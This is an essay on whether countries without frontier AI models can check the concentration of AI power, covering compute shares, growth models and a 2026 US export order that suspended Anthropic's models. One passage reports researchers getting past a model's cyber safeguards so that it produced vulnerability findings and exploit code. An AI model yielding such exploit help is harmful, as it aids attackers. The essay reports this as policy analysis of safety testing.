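# Can countries without frontier AI models prevent the concentration of AI power?

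## What concentration of AI power means, and where non-frontier countries stand

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. People and governments elsewhere buy access to those models, run weaker ones, or go without. But the companies rely heavily on other countries. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes their chips, Malaysia and other states host some of their data centres, and Gulf investors provide some of the funding. These contributions may give those countries some influence over how concentrated AI power becomes, or they may bring in only revenue.

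Concentration of AI power means that a state, a company or a small group uses AI to gain a dominance that others can no longer check. A company that leads its rivals by a year, or earns most of the industry's profits, has not reached that point while competitors, courts, customers and voters can still push back. Market share is therefore fairly indirect evidence of concentration.

### Three forms of concentration

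One state may come to dominate others. In June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users, including those in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier AI is a privilege the producing state can end within days. The withdrawal shows how a government can cut off all of a developer's foreign users when the developer is based in its territory, though this is far from lasting dominance.

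A small group inside a leading state may come to dominate its own country, and through it others. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and tax officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Suppose a president replaced most of them with AI systems that only his office controlled. A court could still rule against him, but few people would be left to enforce the ruling. Statistics on compute (the specialised chips, mostly in data centres, that train and run AI models) are of very little use in assessing this risk, because a country's share of the world's chips doesn't show who inside the country controls them.

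A few companies may dominate everyone else, including governments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If those five refused to serve a hospital chain or a foreign ministry, it would struggle to find the same capacity elsewhere. Public bodies once offered more of an alternative. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of supercomputers in its dataset rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

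Weakening one form of concentration can strengthen another. All five companies are American, so their holdings add to the power of the United States as well as to their own. In June 2026, a leading developer complied with an order from the US government. This suggests that at least one state can still check a company, but the order also demonstrated that state's power over everyone else.

### Non-frontier countries and middle powers

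A non-frontier country is one in which no developer trains models at the frontier, whatever else the country contributes to AI. France and Canada are borderline cases because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release their own general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to third-party estimates as of July 2026, neither company had trained a model above that threshold, so both countries count as non-frontier.

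California's threshold is convenient but somewhat crude, because it stays fixed at 10²⁶ operations while the frontier moves. A French model trained next year with twice that much compute would exceed the threshold and could still be far behind the leading American models. The threshold could also miss a developer that caught up at lower cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek reached performance comparable to leading models while spending less. Compute is a proxy for capability, so where the two differ, capability should determine what counts as frontier.

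A middle power is a non-frontier country with enough economic, industrial or diplomatic weight to affect what larger states do. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, and writers on AI often use it for the richest economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues also include Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study's sample. Including them makes sense in a study of regulation, but for the study of power a draft law matters only if a developer or a larger state would act differently because of it.

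### Who has the compute, the models and the money

Estimates of each country's share of compute are widely cited, often without an explanation of what was counted. Three of them look similar but measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides the newest, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Others |
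|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Where known AI supercomputers stand | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, October 2025 | Which country's firms control the compute | nearly 75% | 15% | Europe 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where the compute supplied since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

A change of method could account for much of the gap between China's 15 and 10 per cent, so these figures don't establish that its share fell. Pilz and colleagues relied on public reports and captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

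Epoch's own data, which apply one method throughout, show that the US share of new AI compute is rising. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the yearly figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), reports the same 78 per cent. The share left for all other countries, including China, fell from nearly 40 per cent to 22 per cent. Those countries are still adding chips because the world total is growing so fast. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2026), estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 and totals 17.1 million "H100-equivalents".

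Analysts measure compute by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used processor from the American company Nvidia, and multiplying by the number of chips. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, because its chips were slower.

Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it are separate facts. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share by location and to Amazon's by ownership, while the customer who rents it may come from anywhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, barely appear as owners. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, though their share may grow. These distinctions matter a great deal for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI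 Lead* estimates that roughly a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026 came from renting chips remotely. The ownership data also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total.

Measuring concentration by the location of compute can show a large fall even when ownership has not changed. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, with many small holders, to 10,000, with one. An American share of 72 per cent contributes 72² = 5,184 points. Suppose American cloud companies moved 10 per cent of the world's compute from the United States to a country that had none. The two countries together would contribute 62² + 10² = 3,944 points,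 a fall of 1,240. An HHI calculated by owner would not change, because the same companies would still own the same machines.

Europe has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers use, whereas the largest American system, xAI's Colossus, already had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of world compute in 2031, China 15 per cent and all other countries outside the United States 11 per cent. That would leave roughly 69 per cent for the United States. These projections could easily be off, but they assume that every region, including Europe, builds more compute.

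Model counts are even more lopsided. The Next Web (2026), reporting Stanford's figures, gives the United States 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, twice China's total for the year before. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, lists 31 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a lower bar than "frontier", so South Korea's five models don't make it a frontier country. When models are weighted by training compute, the United States and China account for almost all of the total, according to a chart by Poleg that uses Epoch's data up to August 2026.

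Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out government funding and don't show where the money came from. American companies raise some of their money abroad, and investing in them is one of the few ways a non-frontier country can buy a position close to the frontier.

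### Income, leverage and control

A country that takes part in AI can gain income, leverage and control. Income includes wages, taxes, rents and returns on shares. Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by harming it or withholding something it needs. Control is the authority to decide what an AI system does, who may use it and when it stops. Gaining one of these often doesn't bring the others, though governments that announce an AI strategy tend to speak as if it did.

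Malaysia earns income from data centres but doesn't decide who gets the chips they need. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the country as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre location by 2026. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for every shipment of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. ChinaTalk explains that buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments monthly. This makes it easier for an American company to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one.

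Taiwan has leverage because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and a halt in deliveries would hurt every American developer. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", meaning all other countries to varying degrees. These terms are useful shorthand for access to models, but they describe Taiwan poorly because the producers depend on it too. Even so, Taiwan has no authority over what American developers build with its chips or whom they serve. It could threaten to stop supplying them, but that is a blunt way to influence a decision and would be expensive for Taiwan.

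Control is the scarcest, and a middle power will find it hard to gain through legislation, the obvious route, because the models are built abroad by companies that it "cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

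Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, is more hopeful. It argues that chipmaking, affordable energy and leadership in regulation can raise a middle power's standing, and that deliberate specialisation can secure lasting influence over the course of AI. That may be true, but higher standing doesn't by itself give a country leverage. To show leverage, a country would have to get a larger state or a company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Chatham House is also asking how a country can secure some agency for itself, and a country could do that, through good contracts and reliable access, while AI power kept concentrating in the same few places.

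### What participation would have to change

Non-frontier countries have five inputs that might help them prevent the concentration of AI power. Taiwan manufactures the chips, Malaysia hosts data centres for foreign companies, and Norway has hydroelectric power to sell to data centre operators. Germany's large manufacturing industry would be a valuable customer because it has useful work for AI to do. The United Arab Emirates invests state-backed capital in the companies that build frontier models.

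Skilled people could have been a sixth item on this list, but a country can't withhold the work of researchers who have moved abroad. According to the essay on the OECD's site, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who left Toronto for San Francisco ten years ago.

The question is whether these countries' participation, compared with only buying AI services, lowers the chance that one state dominates the others, that a small group takes over a leading state, or that a few companies dominate everyone. The answer may differ among these three forms of concentration. For example, Emirati investment in an American developer may make US officials more willing to listen to the Emirates, but it also helps that developer outspend its rivals, which does nothing to prevent dominance by companies.

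Countries that only buy AI services already have some power, because they can switch suppliers or set conditions for entry to their markets. Participation therefore counts only for what it adds to that power. If one country stayed out, others would eventually supply the same inputs. Without Norwegian electricity, a company would build where another country sells power, so Norway's absence would change little. Without Taiwan, the world would still want advanced chips, and another country, quite possibly the United States, would learn to make them over enough years. Taiwan's participation changes who holds the chokepoint (a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that losing them stops production) and for how long. The duration matters because the dominance at issue is lasting. Leverage that runs out in five years can prevent it only if the decisive contest falls within those years or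 the country uses them to obtain something that lasts longer.

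## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

How long a country's leverage has to last depends on how quickly the country that leads in AI could become too powerful for others to constrain. War is one way it could do that. Tom Davidson considers another in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. He asks whether the leading country could grow until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

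A huge economy doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States produces vastly more than North Korea but can't dictate to it, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Today's deterrents might not work against a country with 99 per cent of world output, though, because it would probably also have most of the world's new technology. Davidson sets military matters aside, including the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

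### Growth that rises with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. When all countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Suppose instead that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. An economy producing Y then grows at a rate of kY a year, where k is a constant, and its output after t years is

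Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start. The curve is a hyperbola. As t approaches 1/(kY₀) the denominator falls towards zero and output shoots upwards, and this happens sooner for a larger Y₀. Two countries can follow the same equation and the larger will still leave the smaller behind, because it starts further along the curve. Economists call growth superexponential when the rate itself keeps rising, and the hyperbola is the version that Davidson uses in his charts.

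He also gives a calculation that doesn't assume hyperbolic growth. If a leading country's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) is 50 per cent larger than a rival's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both then speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but that now means seven doublings, so it produces 128 times as much as its rival. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where the distance between them grows although the time between them stays the same.

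### Why AI might cause such growth, and why most economists doubt it

Growth has sped up before. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) described a loop that ran for most of the past 10,000 years, in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Output per person in those economies has risen at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year since about 1900.

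AI that could do nearly all human work might restore the loop, because a country could use its output to build chips and robots that supply more labour. Until now, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes, anyone who accumulated machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. If machines supply the labour too, doubling the machines roughly doubles output, and better technology from the extra research raises output to more than double. The argument depends on this gain from technology. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, growth is hyperbolic only if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and if output falls even slightly short of doubling, ordinary growth returns.

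Most economists don't expect growth as fast as Davidson's argument needs, with the economy doubling every couple of years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year. When asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists gave a median growth forecast of 3.5 per cent for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives the economists' 80 per cent range as 1 to 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, an economy takes about ten years to double.

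One reason for the doubt is that production depends on its slowest steps, or "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers invert matrices quickly, but somebody still has to choose which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only when machines can do the vast majority of these weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft. In their model, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. But the result depends heavily on the speed of automation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic of Jones, reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The critic expects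 at least 30 per cent.

The economists know the historical record well, but all of it comes from economies that needed human workers. They may be right that some essential tasks will still need people. More impressive AI models won't settle this, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

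### A worked example

In this example, world output is 100 and k is 0.001 a year. The leading country produces 45 and five other countries produce 11 each. All six have the same AI technology from the start. The leader's economy initially grows by 4.5 per cent a year and each of the others by 1.1 per cent.

If the five don't trade, each grows alone. After 18 years the leader produces 45 / (1 − 0.001 × 45 × 18) = 45 / 0.19, or about 237. Each of the five produces 11 / 0.802, or about 13.7, for a total of about 69. The leader then produces about 78 per cent of world output.

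If the five trade so freely with one another that they grow as a single economy of 55, by year 18 they produce 55 / (1 − 0.001 × 55 × 18) = 55 / 0.01, or 5,500. The leader still produces 237, but that is now about 4 per cent of the total.

| Year | Leader's share against five separate economies | Leader's share against one bloc of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 57% | 40% |
| 15 | 68% | 31% |
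| 17 | 74% | 18% |
| 18 | 78% | 4% |

The bloc's curve becomes vertical shortly after year 18, but the dates mean little because the value of k is invented. With other values of k, a modest difference in starting size still eventually determines almost the entire outcome.

Growth could not keep accelerating forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) is about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but much of the mathematics also applies to economies. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, whether to train a model or to produce a new generation of chips. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may become exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, and eventually it levels off. If the acceleration stopped in year 15 and all six economies then grew at the same rate, their relative sizes would again stop changing. The leader would stay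 at 68 per cent against the five separate economies, which is a very strong position but far below 99 per cent.

A leader that gets the technology first can win from a smaller starting size. Suppose the bloc of 55 has to wait for the technology. If the bloc doesn't grow at all in the meantime, the leader overtakes it after about four years. If the bloc grows at an ordinary 3 per cent a year, the leader takes about eight years. With k ten times larger, and the leader growing at 45 per cent a year from the outset, the leader takes less than five months to overtake a bloc that doesn't grow.

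Countries are already adopting AI at different speeds. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found much heavier use in richer countries and warned that this could reverse the recent convergence in living standards. But non-frontier countries can also adopt AI early if someone sells them the technology. Singapore and Canada were among the heaviest users, at 4.6 and 2.9 times the level expected from their populations.

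### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The first of Davidson's four objections to his own argument is that countries trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy than like several, so the competition is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, it would face a bloc three times its size and fall behind. To outgrow the countries it excludes from trade, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its trading partners.

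Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, according to the Forethought essay. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose similarly, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States alone would produce about 70 per cent of world output. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds. The analogy is rather loose. Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 per cent of world output, so it is weak evidence of how a country could pass 50 per cent.

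A bloc could reach a majority of world GDP more easily than a single country could. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 per cent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. On these rounded figures, the bloc would lose its majority if any member left, even Australia. Adding South Korea and Taiwan would widen the margin, but the bloc would still lose its majority without the European Union.

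Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way from a quarter of world output to more than half, because its alternative to a deal would be to stop trading and watch its share shrink. This seems right if the other countries bargain together. But if they bargain one at a time, like the five separate economies in the example, each country that fails to reach a deal falls behind, while the leader doesn't. The leader could then offer each country poor terms, and it would be difficult to keep the countries united against such offers.

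### No country makes everything

The equation treats output as a single good, but a real economy needs thousands of different goods, including some it can't make. Before the United States could produce more advanced chips on its own, it would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. But if it cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also decouple gradually, or threaten to end trade to get a deal that left it free to outgrow the others.

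This reply works only if all countries lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 55 units and the other countries produce 45. If the leader loses two thirds of its output in a break and the others lose half of theirs, the leader is left with 18.3 units and the others with 22.5, so it no longer has a majority. A supplier of something hard to replace can cause such an uneven loss, at least until the leader builds a replacement.

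Fast growth weakens such a threat. A government that expected output to double every year, or eventually every week, might accept a severe but short loss in return for permanent dominance. A supplier would do better to use its leverage before growth became that fast.

### Technological diffusion and the precedent for later exclusions

Davidson takes the third objection, technological diffusion, most seriously. This is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, by trade, copying or theft. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which is why Japan and later China could grow much faster than the United States. AI also spreads this way. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make similar systems easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Buyers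 of a robot can take it apart to copy it.

A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop much of this spread of technology, mostly by restraining its own companies. When an American firm sells new technology abroad, the United States gets richer, but people in the buyer's country also learn from the technology. The firm has no reason to care about that second effect. The US government would have to forbid sales that raise American GDP now but lower America's share of world GDP later, and it would risk losing those customers to Chinese companies.

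Outgrowing the rest of the world would also be difficult for the United States because most factories and workers are in other countries, and AI is worth more when it can direct them. Davidson expects American AI systems to show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany no matter who took the profits.

The last objection Davidson considers is that a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent for splits among its own members. If 100 people each control 1 per cent of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that people do take such risks, as coups show, and that AI might help the members make binding commitments. He gives more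 weight to two other replies. An ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc in a way that no later splinter group could copy, and a single country doesn't face this problem because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concludes in the Forethought essay that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep its share of world output below 90 per cent. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make the effort, by extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could also try to block diffusion, in order to outgrow the United States and its allies. A small group that had seized power in Washington could do so too, using obedient AI systems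 to run the government and block trade.

Some middle powers, such as Germany or Japan, might belong to a bloc with the United States that outgrows the rest of the world. Whether their membership prevents the United States from dominating depends on how much influence they keep inside the bloc. Their membership would not help India or Brazil if those countries were left out.

### Kokotajlo's reply

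Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that Davidson expects too much diffusion, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made a leader's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rare. Once AI systems did the research, few if any humans would know the important secrets, so spies would have almost nobody to recruit, and Kokotajlo thinks it is easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

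The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps to show where the two disagree. A follower advances through its own research and by copying, and copying closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month, which Gan sets at about 10.6 per cent. At that rate, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing.

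Under the same copying rule, if the technology grows exponentially and the follower does no research of its own, the follower settles at a constant fraction of the leader's level. That fraction is d / (d + g), where d is the monthly rate of copying and g is the monthly rate of growth. If the technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the follower stays at about 98 per cent of the leader's level. If it doubles every year, the follower stays at 65 per cent, and if it doubles every month, at only 13 per cent. Gan chose the copying rate to illustrate a scenario and didn't measure it, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how far a country that relies on copying would fall behind when growth is faster.

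Kokotajlo in effect keeps d fixed while g rises. Davidson replies that foreigners will have powerful AI too, so copying should speed up along with inventing. He also thinks that more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spies, for example when an American company sells its products to German customers. Kokotajlo grants that diffusion might be almost a hundred times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had AI workforces as good as the leader's, but he doesn't expect them to have such workforces in time.

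His claim about small nations is less convincing. He imagined an Israel six months ahead of everyone else, with 5 per cent of the world's compute. He conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up fairly quickly, and had to assume otherwise to continue the example. Non-frontier countries have so little of the world's compute that a small one is very unlikely to get such a lead.

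### A single company, and resources in space

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Then, before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. He estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

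He first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks the nine months should start later, after AI has rapidly improved its own software, which makes monthly doubling less far-fetched. The company would have less trouble with diffusion than a country, because it can coordinate its own sales. But its factories would have to be in some country, whose government could tax them or shut them down.

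A country might also seize resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever could collect the rest would control far more energy than all of today's economies combined. If countries claimed space in proportion to their GDP, the relative sizes of their economies wouldn't change, but they would if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Even proportional claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Without claims in space, a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing and the others would catch up, but a leader with 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would stay ahead.

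### Which kinds of participation matter

If one of the five countries with 11 each in the earlier example joins the leader with 45, the leader's bloc starts with 56 and the other four countries, trading together, start with 44. After 17 years the leader's bloc holds 87 per cent of world output, whereas the leader would have held 18 per cent against all five together. The country that switched sides would probably prosper, since it could keep its share of a fast-growing bloc, but the other four would lose out. A middle power can therefore benefit greatly from participating in AI while making it more likely that one bloc dominates the rest.

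In Davidson's model, countries that try to spread power by selling inputs to the leader instead help it pull away, unless they also get something that speeds up their own growth or that of countries outside the leader's bloc. If Norway sells electricity to an American developer, or the Emirates invest in one, they earn income, but the American economy also grows faster. Using AI in industry looks more promising, because a German manufacturer that learns to build robots with American AI raises output outside the United States and makes the technology harder to contain.

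If the economists in the survey are right and growth is 2.5 or even 3.5 per cent a year, shares of world output will shift slowly, and a country that falls behind will have decades to respond. If Davidson is right, it will have much less time, and the most useful thing it can have when growth takes off is AI nearly as good as the leader's. He and Kokotajlo both think a country with such AI could copy new technology almost as fast as the leader invents it. A country without frontier models would have to get that AI from someone else.

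## Access to frontier models, and the substitutes for it

Countries without frontier models mostly buy access to them from American companies, and the US government can order those companies to stop providing it, as it did in June 2026. A country that loses access could run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can use it), turn to Chinese suppliers, or build a frontier model jointly with other countries. The better these substitutes are, the less a government has to concede to keep its access to American models.

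### How users lost Anthropic's models and got them back

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 2 June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations, as Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reported. Anthropic didn't name the countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all three of which supply chips or chipmaking machines.

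A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

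On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models that evening.

The letter, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes, restricted only foreign persons. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that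 the other six G7 governments were upset about "differential treatment" of users outside the United States, which wrongly suggests that Americans kept Fable.

Two weeks later the government did favour Americans. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

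Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 partners, all approved by the US government (The Next Web, 2026). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, later wrote that the government had barred a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a government request and adds that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. With Anthropic's best models offline at the time, OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

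The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too. When the controls on Anthropic ended, the company was still working out with US officials when its foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown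 knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

Answering a foreigner's prompt probably doesn't count as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive only its answers, not its parameters or source code. The department could reply that a rival can train a model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules let foreigners in the United States have finished software, even though a skilled engineer could work hard to recover something like its source code. The Harvard essay questions whether distillation should be treated differently.

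An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later. The legal doubts offer foreign governments only modest reassurance, because a lawsuit takes months and Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which deals with allies, therefore had no guaranteed chance to object.

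### What the chip-supplying allies did

South Korea supplies memory for AI chips, the Netherlands supplies ASML's machines, and Japan supplies materials and other equipment. Any of these countries could have delayed deliveries or export approvals, or threatened to. There is no public sign that any of them did.

South Korea had reason to complain, because Samsung, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the national internet security agency had joined Glasswing only ten days before the cut-off. But an official at the science ministry told Herald Business that the government was "calmly" working to clarify the facts. On 18 June, with the models still offline, the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026). The suggestion that the country should use its place in the chip supply chain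 as leverage did appear in the press, for example in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026).

The G7 leaders happened to meet in Evian, France, that same week. President Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for access, and he warned that American AI companies could lose value if their products can be switched off like a light, Newsday (2026) reported. He also promised more money for French AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Fortune (2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, attended the leaders' lunch on AI. He told POLITICO (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that the leaders had not discussed the suspension directly and had talked instead about how supply chains depend on one another,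 which is the nearest thing on record to a mention of chips.

The settlement that ended the controls addressed the American security complaint. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks, in more than 99 per cent of cases, the technique Amazon had found, and it promised US officials earlier access to future models. The government was also under pressure at home. American customers had lost Fable, and members of the House of Representatives had questioned the worldwide licence requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Allied governments may have pressed harder in private, but no public evidence indicates that they shortened the cut-off.

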